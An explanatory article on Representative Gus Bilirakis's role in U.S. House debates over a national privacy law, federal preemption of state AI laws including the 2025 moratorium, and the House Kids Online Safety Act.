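# Gus Bilirakis on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws and Children's Online Safety

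## Bilirakis, his subcommittee and the attempt at a national privacy law

Gus Bilirakis (born 1963) is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has represented part of the Tampa Bay area of Florida in the U.S. House of Representatives since January 2007. He chairs the House subcommittee that handles consumer protection, data privacy, and much of the chamber's legislation on artificial intelligence and children's online safety. Many states already had their own rules when Congress began writing national ones, which complicates all of these bills.

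Bilirakis ran the probate and estate-planning practice he took over from his father, and served in the Florida House of Representatives from 1998 to 2006. His father, Michael Bilirakis, held the congressional seat before him. On November 3, 2026, Gus Bilirakis won another term in a redrawn 12th District that covers parts of Pasco and Hillsborough counties (Meszaros, *Pasco County election results*, 2026).

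### The subcommittee and its chair

Bilirakis chairs the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade, part of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its subjects include consumer protection, product safety, data privacy and the work of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He also chaired the subcommittee in the previous Congress, from 2023 to the start of 2025, when it was called Innovation, Data and Commerce.

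Most of the bills that pass through the subcommittee would rely on the FTC for enforcement. The agency's basic power comes from a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but it ordinarily cannot seek fines for a first offense under that ban. Drafters of consumer bills get around this by treating a violation of the new law as a violation of an FTC rule. The agency can then seek civil penalties immediately, along with court orders to stop the conduct.

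A subcommittee chair calls hearings, decides which bills come up (in practice together with the chair of the full committee) and presides over markups, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward. At a markup on September 1, 2026, the subcommittee considered a bill by Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, that included a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Houchin offered a substitute text without the ban, as Roll Call reported in *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The resulting version would require a parent's consent before a platform could process the data of a user under 16. The subcommittee approved it by voice vote over Democratic opposition.

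A subcommittee vote only sends a bill to the full committee, which does not have to act on it. Only the full committee can report a bill to the House, and the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor. The full committee's chair, currently Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, can also take up a bill without waiting for the subcommittee.

Bilirakis's time as subcommittee chair is about to end. The majority party holds every committee and subcommittee chair in the House, and Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Bilirakis could then be at most the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority, who can question witnesses and offer amendments but does not set the agenda. Bills that have not become law also lapse when the old Congress ends, so sponsors have to reintroduce them.

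### What a federal law can do to a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, and Congress can decide how widely or narrowly it does so. Congress has mostly preempted state privacy laws narrowly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) explains. No general federal law governs what companies do with personal data. Separate statutes cover health records, bank data, credit reports and the data of children under 13, and most of them allow states to set stricter rules.

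Many states have gone further. California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2018, and at least eighteen other states had followed by August 2025. Californians' right to ask data brokers to delete their data is a good test of what preemption does. Data brokers compile and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so an ordinary person has trouble even identifying them. California's Delete Act of 2023 directs the state's privacy agency to set up a single mechanism through which residents can send a deletion request to every registered broker.

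If Congress passed a weaker rule requiring each broker to delete a person's data when that person asks it directly, whether California could keep its single request would depend on how Congress wrote the preemption clause.

The Delete Act would probably survive if the federal law relied on conflict preemption alone, which displaces only state laws that a company cannot obey together with the federal law or that obstruct its purpose. A broker could honor both kinds of request, but the purpose test leaves some risk. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred a state lawsuit over a missing driver's airbag because federal regulators had meant to leave carmakers a choice among restraints. If Congress had deliberately let brokers choose how to receive deletion requests, a court might reason the same way about California's mechanism. But the Supreme Court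 sets a high threshold for such arguments and requires an actual conflict, not a hypothetical one.

A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. The statute might add that a state law giving consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent with it, which would remove most of the doubt about whether the state law survives. The Delete Act would stand, and people in states with no such law would gain the federal right. Federal health and financial privacy laws contain similar language.

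A federal ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed or supplement. It would override California's Delete Act even if a broker could easily comply with both laws. Californians would again have to write to brokers one at a time, but a company that operates in fifty states would have only one rule to follow.

A few words can determine how much state law a ceiling preempts. Some federal statutes preempt state laws on a subject "covered by" the federal one, which the Supreme Court reads to mean that the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject. In a 1993 railroad case, the Court held that federal speed limits covered, and therefore preempted, a claim that a train had gone too fast. But a federal requirement to follow a manual on the size, color and shape of crossing signs did not cover a claim that the warnings at the crossing were inadequate. Other statutes preempt state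 laws "related to" a subject, which includes nearly anything connected to it. California could plausibly argue that a duty to answer individual requests does not "cover" a state-run system for reaching every broker at once, but that argument would have little chance if the statute said "related to".

Congress can narrow either phrase with a savings clause, which lists state laws that stay in force. The privacy bill that Bilirakis cosponsored in 2024 used "covered by" and had a long savings clause. The privacy bill he backed in 2026 would preempt much more state law.

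### The American Privacy Rights Act

On April 7, 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). They chaired the Senate and House committees responsible for privacy legislation, so the draft started with better prospects than most.

APRA's central provision would have let a company collect, use, keep or transfer personal data only as far as was necessary and proportionate to provide something the consumer had asked for, or for one of fifteen purposes listed in the bill, such as market research or the defense of legal claims. Most comprehensive state laws instead tie a company's use of data to whatever purpose the company has disclosed. Sensitive data, which included health, financial and precise location information, would have had further protection, according to the Congressional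 Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). A weather app, for instance, could have used a phone's location to produce a forecast, but would have needed the owner's express consent to pass that location on.

The bill would have given people the right to see, correct, delete and export their data, and to opt out of targeted advertising and most transfers to other companies. Silence or continued use of a service did not count as consent, and refusing could take at most one more step than agreeing. Data brokers would have had to register with the FTC, and a revised House draft in May required the agency to create a "Delete My Data" mechanism covering all of them, in effect a national version of California's Delete Act. The early drafts also banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required the largest companies to assess the effects of their algorithms. Small businesses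 were exempt.

The FTC, state officials and individuals could all have enforced the bill. The FTC would have gained a new bureau, and authority over nonprofits and telephone carriers that normally fall outside its reach. The right of individuals to sue, known as a private right of action, was the most contested form of enforcement. It applied only to listed violations, including breaches of the consent rules and of the rights to access and delete data. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages and legal fees. In most cases the person first had to give the company 60 days' written notice, and a company that fixed the problem in that time could avoid a court order. For claims involving minors or a "substantial privacy harm", the bill overrode contract terms that force customers into private arbitration.

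The bargain also included preemption. The *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), as McMorris Rodgers introduced it in June, would have forbidden states to adopt or keep any law "covered by" its provisions, even a stricter one. It would have exempted sixteen categories of state law, including general consumer protection statutes, civil rights laws, contract and tort law, and rules on employee and student privacy, health records, wiretapping, telephone solicitation and data breach notification.

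APRA's list did not expressly preserve some well-known state laws, including the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue over misuse of fingerprints and face scans. Instead, if the conduct took place mainly in Illinois, someone who won a federal claim over biometric data could have received what the Illinois act allowed as of December 31, 2024, regardless of later amendments.

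The June text treated state laws protecting children and teenagers differently. It preempted them only where they conflicted with the federal law and said that states could enact greater protection, though it barred states from exceeding its privacy protections for adults. Axios, in *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), listed this provision among the late changes. It is an early sign of how much harder state law is to override when it concerns children.

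### From hearing to canceled markup

Bilirakis's subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on April 17, 2024, at which every witness agreed that APRA was the best chance of getting a comprehensive privacy law. By then objections had begun to arrive, several addressed to Bilirakis. California's privacy agency wrote to him and McMorris Rodgers that Congress should set a floor that states could exceed. It feared APRA would wipe out protections such as one in draft state regulations that would let people refuse the use of their personal information to train automated decision-making systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Bilirakis and the panel's senior Democrat, Jan Schakowsky, to ask for strong preemption. It thought APRA's preemption clause was too narrow and opposed the right to sue.

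The subcommittee marked up the bill on May 23, only about 36 hours after the revised text appeared, according to the R Street Institute's *Analyzing the Latest Changes to the American Privacy Rights Act*. Members submitted no amendments because they assumed the full committee would settle the details, and the subcommittee approved the draft. Members' complaints were mostly about children. The new draft included a section updating the 1998 children's privacy law, but it did not extend that law to teenagers or change the test of when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. Neither preemption nor the right to sue came up that day, according to IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*.

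Groups outside Congress disagreed about the bill's preemption clause. The Record reported in *As markup nears, knives come out for comprehensive data privacy legislation* that a coalition of business and technology groups had attacked the bill for failing to create a uniform standard and had called full preemption essential. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, made the same complaint in *ATR Opposes the American Privacy Rights Act* and warned that the right to sue would enrich trial lawyers. EFF's *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA’s Approach to Preemption* (2024), a June 17 letter from local, state and national advocacy groups, opposed the clause as potentially too broad.

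Redrafting probably could not have satisfied both camps. Business groups saw every category in the savings clause as an area where fifty different rules might continue, or where courts would have to decide whether a state law was preempted. California saw a federal ceiling as a limit that would stop protection from growing once the bill passed, whatever companies invented later. APRA proposed a compromise that could last only as long as each side kept what it was promised. States would lose much of their power to legislate, and individuals would gain strong federal rights that they could enforce themselves.

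In June the committee's leaders dropped the section on civil rights and algorithms from the version that circulated before the full committee's markup, including its ban on discriminatory uses of data and its required impact assessments. McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill on June 25. The committee canceled the markup scheduled for June 27, and APRA never received another vote.

Bilirakis was one of the bill's three original cosponsors, with Schakowsky and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat. This is the firmest evidence of where he stood in 2024. It shows that he was willing to cosponsor a bill that let individuals sue and let states go further to protect children. It does not show whether he would have chosen those terms himself or accepted them for the sake of a deal his committee chair had struck.

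### The Republican bill of 2026

House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. In February of that year, Guthrie also set up a working group to try again for a national privacy law, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*. This time Republicans bargained among themselves. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, said its instructions included finding a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans", and that the previous Congress had shown how hard it was to agree even within one party. The group read more than 250 responses to a request for information. On April 21, 2026, Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act. Joyce said that every member of the working group was an original cosponsor.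 Bilirakis was not among them, so his role was to give the bill a hearing as chair.

Bilirakis made his case for a national standard at the June 3 hearing, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. When Americans ask whether their data is protected, he said, "the answer depends entirely on which state they're in", and for millions of them the answer is no. He called this unacceptable for consumers and for small businesses facing a "confusing patchwork of state mandates". He said the bill took the best ideas from the state laws. He and Guthrie had made a similar point when they announced the hearing, describing the bill as a model that "red, blue and purple states" had already enacted, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *House Panel to Hold Hearing on Major Data Privacy Bill*.

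The 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law are a good reason for Congress to act, but a federal floor, which states could exceed, would give their residents rights just as well as a ceiling would. The case for a ceiling has to rest on the cost of the patchwork of state laws. Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the panel that fragmented privacy law could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, a fifth of it borne by small firms. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, counted 22 states with comprehensive laws and said that 21 of them share the same core structure, which suggests that the laws are more consistent than critics of the patchwork say. But she also counted at least 30 amendments that had begun to make those laws diverge.

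The SECURE Data Act follows that common state structure. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Consumers could correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling used for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. They would have to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for their disclosed purposes, an approach APRA had tried to replace. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, and individuals could not sue.

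The bill would also preempt all state laws related to its provisions. Pallone told the hearing that this would end Maryland's ban on the sale of sensitive information and California's one-step deletion from data brokers. He also named state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breach notices, civil rights and children's online safety, all of which APRA had expressly protected. Pallone opposed the bill, and courts might read the clause less broadly than he did, but the Supreme Court has described the phrase "related to" as "deliberately expansive". He added that states would lose the ability to respond to new harms from technologies such as AI.

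Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that the limit on collection would have little effect because a company could write its disclosed purposes as broadly as it liked. EPIC (2026) summed up her position as a preference for no federal law over this one. That position is easy to understand for a Californian but harder to defend to someone in a state with no privacy law, who would gain rights under the bill. Some Republicans at the hearing were also uneasy. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing any of their data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that online consent means much when people, himself included, click "yes" without reading.

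Bilirakis closed his exchange with Pallone by promising that they would work together. On June 22, Guthrie and Pallone announced a bipartisan deal on the KIDS Act, a separate package of children's online safety measures that included privacy and data broker provisions, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The amended package contained a national data broker registry, as APRA had, and preempted a narrower set of state laws than the earlier version. The House passed it that month. The SECURE Data Act was still pending in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats control.

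## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and the federal framework proposed since

APRA and the SECURE Data Act would both have replaced state privacy rules with federal ones. The moratorium House Republicans proposed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but it set no federal rules for AI companies to replace them. It was one subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill.

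### What states could not have enforced

The clause, reprinted in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of an automated decision system covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation meant to replace or materially influence a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants or screens tenants would usually qualify.

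The ban would have applied only to enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* described this as unlikely.

The clause exempted laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up its adoption, for instance by simplifying permits. It allowed requirements under generally applicable laws if they treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. States could charge fees or require bonds if these were reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI and comparable systems. Before the House vote, Republicans added an exception for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

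Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, which took effect a week before the committee vote, is a useful test case. It requires companies that offer these chatbots to tell users they are not talking to a human. It also restricts advertising in the conversation and largely bars the companies from selling or sharing users' health information. The state can impose civil fines for violations.

None of the moratorium's exceptions would have covered this Utah law, because it restricts chatbots, its disclosure and data rules apply only to AI, and its penalties are not criminal. Utah could have kept the law but could not have enforced it until 2035. If a company falsely advertised its chatbot as a licensed therapist, the state could probably still have used its law against deceptive sales practices, which is not specific to AI.

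It was less certain than the bill's supporters suggested that ordinary consumer laws would survive the moratorium. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, described the exceptions for AI-friendly laws, general laws and fees as alternatives. But the text joined those conditions with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them, and an ordinary consumer law does not have promoting AI as its main purpose. Supporters could answer that such a law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception, but courts would have had to settle the question.

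Under the criminal exception, Utah might have kept its chatbot rules in force by making violations a crime. The state could then have prosecuted a company for breaking them, even though it could not have enforced the same rules with a simple fine.

### Through the House and out of the Senate

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 seats. Most other legislation needs 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule lets opponents challenge provisions in a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aims.

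The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, argued that the moratorium was needed to protect this investment because conflicting state laws would interfere with the new systems. John Joyce added that a patchwork of state laws might keep useful tools from being built, or raise their price for the government. But the funding had little connection to the moratorium, because the money was for one department's modernization program, while the moratorium would have protected companies selling AI to anyone.

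The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved that part of the bill by 29 votes to 24 at its markup on May 13 and 14, after rejecting Frank Pallone's amendment to remove the moratorium by 24 to 29. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) gives these totals without names. Democrats were united in opposition, so the 29 votes in favor came from the committee's 30 Republicans, very probably including Bilirakis. The committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) records that he also voted against a Democratic amendment to the same part of the bill.

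The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by a single vote, 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Bilirakis voted for it, and in July he voted for the final version, which no longer contained the moratorium. Neither vote is strong evidence of his view of the moratorium, because the bill also rewrote much of the tax code and cut Medicaid, and few Republicans would have defeated it over state AI laws.

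In June, Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium to make a ten-year pause a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband program, so a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by giving up the funds. Late that month, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version with an exemption for child safety laws. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn soon withdrew her support.

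On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, which President Trump signed on July 4. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes its removal to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Conservatives had objected on the merits as well as on federalism grounds. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* warned that the House clause would stop states from enforcing sensible safeguards.

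### The hearing Bilirakis chaired

During this debate, Bilirakis spoke most clearly about AI regulation at a subcommittee hearing on May 21, 2025, the day before the House vote. According to Obernolte, the hearing had been planned before the markup, but much of the discussion was about the moratorium.

In his opening statement, Bilirakis argued that Congress should be careful about adding obligations because AI "is already regulated by longstanding laws that protect consumers". He said heavy rules could stop a small start-up from becoming the next great American company, and that China was close behind the United States. He cited the European Union's AI Act as a warning. When questions began, he asked Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce whether Europe was targeting American companies, which he said had paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's privacy law.

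This argument opposed heavy regulation by anyone and did not directly address the states. His prepared text, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, does not mention the moratorium. The official transcript, the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that he did not name it at any other point in the hearing.

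In his unscripted remarks, Bilirakis seemed to favor a national law. When Jan Schakowsky said that members should put consumers first and talk about smart regulation, he said he "couldn't agree more". He also told the panel that Obernolte was working hard on a federal framework. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, complained that Republican leaders had blocked the 2024 privacy bill, and Bilirakis replied that Democratic leaders had done the same to an earlier one. He wanted both parties to get privacy and AI legislation "across the finish line". These remarks are consistent both with seeing the moratorium as a step toward federal rules and with preferring to write the federal rules first.

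The witnesses were more direct. Heather supported a moratorium as a "timeout" while Congress worked out a national approach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that state legislatures had produced about 1,000 AI bills that defined "artificial intelligence" differently. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain taxes on the internet, as a precedent. It is a limited precedent because it left state consumer protection laws in place.

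Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said that a digital-asset company he had founded struggled against larger rivals because it could not afford the lawyers to follow each state's requirements. Obernolte used the same point to answer the charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech. He said that large companies can cope with a thousand different laws but "two innovators in a garage" cannot.

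That argument is plausible, but the hearing produced little evidence of how much state AI laws cost. Most of the 1,000 bills were only proposals. The most ambitious state law, Colorado's, was not yet in force, and Heather acknowledged there was no good data on what complying with it would cost. Supporters relied heavily on European figures instead, including an estimate of €330,000 to meet one requirement of the EU's AI Act. They could also cite Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's law, then criticized its complexity and endorsed a federal moratorium.

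Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large technology companies, argued that the European comparison was misplaced. She said that about half of the proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes, and that other bills addressed scams or required companies to disclose their use of AI in fields such as health care and employment. She added that many small businesses buy AI products and need protection from exaggerated claims about those products.

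Kak also challenged the view, which Bilirakis shared, that existing law was enough. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and some harms cannot be undone. She described the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. As Thierer pointed out, states can use existing law against companies that use AI to commit fraud or to discriminate. Existing law is less effective against a chatbot that fosters emotional dependence in a child, because older statutes were not written to address that.

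### Preemption before protection

Opponents objected most to suspending state laws before a federal framework was in place. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said Republicans were putting "the cart before the horse." Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, urged them to pass national protections before dealing with preemption, and pointed out that the Kids Online Safety Act had not reached the House floor. In a statement that Schrier read for him, Pallone noted that the House's own AI task force, which Obernolte had led, had advised Congress to define the scope of any preemption precisely.

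This objection was especially hard to answer when it concerned protecting children. Schrier warned that states would be unable to strengthen protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The criminal-penalty exception probably addressed much of that problem, since laws against such material are largely criminal. But it did not exempt civil rules like those Utah had adopted, such as a requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is AI.

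Obernolte told critics to read the bill. He said states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican and former police officer, asked whether the exceptions would still let states keep children safe, and Thierer said they would, through laws that apply to all technologies. Obernolte also said nobody wanted the pause to last ten years. He said he would have preferred months, but that a long moratorium would get everyone to negotiate.

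He drew the opposite lesson from the failure of privacy legislation. He argued that states had become so attached to their privacy laws that they were now the main opponents of a national standard, and that Congress had to act on AI before states became just as attached to their AI laws.

California's campaign against APRA supports part of that diagnosis. But the moratorium would also have removed one of the strongest reasons for companies to accept a federal law. APRA's sponsors could offer business groups preemption in exchange for new consumer rights. The moratorium would have given companies ten years of preemption without having to accept new consumer rights, and they could have lost it by agreeing to anything stricter. At the hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but thought the moratorium would give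 Congress another reason to delay.

### From the defense bill to the White House

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress. They abandoned the idea in early December after opposition from both parties.

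Ron DeSantis, the governor of Bilirakis's home state of Florida, was one of the most prominent Republican opponents. He called stripping states of their authority over AI a subsidy to Big Tech and said it would stop them from protecting children from predatory applications. In December he proposed AI legislation for Florida that included parental controls on minors' use of chatbots. A broad federal moratorium would have made such state rules largely unenforceable.

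On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

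The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. It said the proposal should not preempt state child safety laws, a concession to the objection that had helped defeat the moratorium. The order's instructions to the Justice Department contained no such exemption, so a child safety law could in principle still face a lawsuit. It was also unclear which laws counted as child safety laws. Utah's chatbot law, for example, gives teenagers and adults the same protections, so a drafter could have included it in the exemption or left it out.

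The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, which left Congress to write the law. None of these steps required action by Bilirakis's subcommittee. Party leaders decided what to seek in the defense bill, and the White House issued the order and the framework.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had been on opposite sides at Bilirakis's hearing, released a compromise in the form of a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had denounced the 2025 moratorium as a giveaway to the technology industry.

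This time the preemption came with federal rules. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to prepare risk plans before releasing them, and would give legal protection to employees who report dangers. It would also establish in law a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, raise penalties for fraud committed with AI, and pay for research and education. These measures would give the public something in exchange for the states' loss of some authority, which critics had found missing a year earlier.

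The draft was also narrower, focusing on laws about how companies develop models, while the 2025 moratorium covered laws on how anyone used AI. Utah's chatbot law would be more likely to survive under the draft because it governs a service offered to the public. That would still depend on where the final text drew the line between developing a model and deploying it, since one company may do both. State laws on the development of advanced models would be much more likely to be preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) singled out a new California law as one that the draft would preempt.

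In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it, as written, worse than no bill. Critics of the 2025 moratorium could say that it offered nothing in return for limiting state powers. The new draft did offer federal protections, so its critics had to judge whether these were worth the powers that states would lose.

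Industry, labor and civil society organizations also objected to it. State lawmakers feared another attempt to take away their power to legislate, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Weaker requirements might have pleased the administration, but they would have made the loss of state authority harder to justify.

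Bilirakis was not among the six members who released the draft. The group included Scott Franklin, another Florida Republican, and Erin Houchin, who served on Bilirakis's subcommittee, as did both lead authors. Bilirakis also left sponsorship of the SECURE Data Act to others, and his absence from the group is not evidence that he opposed the draft.

By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). As of December 2026, no general federal moratorium on state AI laws is in force, but the executive order still exposes states to lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January will still face both of Obernolte's problems: the growing number of state laws and the states' growing attachment to them.

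## The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act

Bilirakis let others lead on national privacy and AI legislation, but the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is his own bill. It would require social media platforms to give users under 17 safer settings, give their parents some control, and have policies against certain harms. Since April 2024 he has sponsored two quite different versions, and in June 2026 the House passed a third as part of the KIDS Act. The Senate's KOSA would go further by imposing a duty of care on platforms, which would legally require them to take reasonable care that design features do not cause listed harms to minors.

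### How the House bill would work

The text the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers a platform only if it meets five conditions. It must be open to the public, let users create profiles that others can find and follow, exist primarily for sharing user-generated content, use design features that promote engagement, and use personal information for advertising or recommendations. Instagram and TikTok would almost certainly qualify, but a streaming service that shows only studio films would not, and many messaging apps probably would not either. The text sets no minimum size, so a small social network would have to comply.

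Suppose a 14-year-old girl opens an account on one of these platforms and gives her real birth date. The company then knows that she is a minor, which triggers most of its obligations. It would have to explain its safeguards before she finished registering and make reasonable efforts to inform a parent.

Her account would start with the most protective settings the platform offers. She could limit who can contact her, hide whether she is online, keep her profile from being recommended to known adults, and restrict the sharing of her location with other companies. She could also limit features that encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scrolling and push notifications, and opt out of personalized recommendations. Frank Pallone told the House that platforms would have to turn these recommendations off, but the bill describes an opt-out, so it is unclear whether her feed would start without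 them.

The girl could loosen these settings, but the company could not encourage her to do so. Her parents could see her privacy settings but not change them, since the bill lets only parents of children under 13 do that. They could restrict her purchases and limit her time on the platform, but not block her from it entirely. They would also get an alert when someone first asked to message her. She could refuse the request or turn off direct messages.

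The parental tools would be on by default only for children under 13. *Bilirakis Announces Kids Online Safety Act to Protect Children and Teens* (2025), a press release from Bilirakis's office about the previous version, said the tools must be enabled by default but left out the age limit.

If a stranger on a platform offered a girl pills, she or any other user could report it. The company would have to confirm that it had received the report and give a substantive response within ten days, or sooner if someone was in immediate danger. The reporting rules would not require it to remove the stranger's account. A separate provision would bar the platform from showing her ads for drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

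An independent auditor would examine the platform within 18 months of enactment and every year after that. The audit would cover the number of minors the company knows about, the time they spend on the platform, how often they and their parents use the safeguards, and how many reports of each type of harm the company receives. The company would send the results to the FTC within 30 days and publish some of them within 45.

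The June version appears to contain a drafting error in the list of figures a company must publish. The December 2025 version included the number of reports for each type of harm. The June version inserted a new item, on the use of messaging controls, before it without updating the cross-reference. A company would therefore have to publish how often teenagers used messaging controls, but could leave out how many reports of sexual exploitation or drug sales it had received.

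The FTC could seek civil penalties for a first violation, and state attorneys general could sue in federal court for damages, restitution or an order to stop the conduct. A state would have to notify the FTC, which could join the case. If the federal government had already sued a company, states could not sue it over the same violations until that case ended. Parents could not sue under KOSA, though the KIDS Act would leave their state tort and product liability claims intact.

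### Three versions in two years

Bilirakis introduced the first version on April 9, 2024, with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, as his main partner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) was similar to the Senate's bill. It covered social media, as well as online games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors were likely to use. It also contained a duty of care for the largest platforms for user-generated content, those with at least $2.5 billion in annual revenue or 150 million monthly users. These platforms would have had to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, cyberbullying and sexual exploitation.

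The bill passed the subcommittee by voice vote in May. In September the full committee took up a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024). It lowered the thresholds to $1 billion or 100 million users but shortened the list of harms, replacing anxiety, depression, eating disorders and suicidal behavior with the promotion of "inherently dangerous acts" likely to cause serious injury, serious emotional disturbance or death.

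The committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how Castor or Bilirakis voted. Miller (2024) reported in *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* that the Senate had passed its own version 91 to 3 that July. The House bill went no further, according to Plural's legislative tracking page *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024).

Bilirakis reintroduced KOSA in December 2025 as H.R. 6484, without the duty of care. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), which he offered at the markup, required "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: threats of physical violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol; and financial harm from deceptive practices. It covered only platforms used predominantly for user-generated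 content and dropped the option to turn off personalized recommendations.

The subcommittee forwarded the bill on December 11 by a vote of 13 to 10. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 1* (2025) shows that all the Republicans who voted supported it and all the Democrats who voted opposed it. Those Democrats included Castor, who had helped introduce the bill's predecessor. The vote does not show which change she objected to most. Other Democrats complained about both the weaker duties and the bill's limits on state law. Lori Trahan called the combination the worst of all worlds, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills* (2025).

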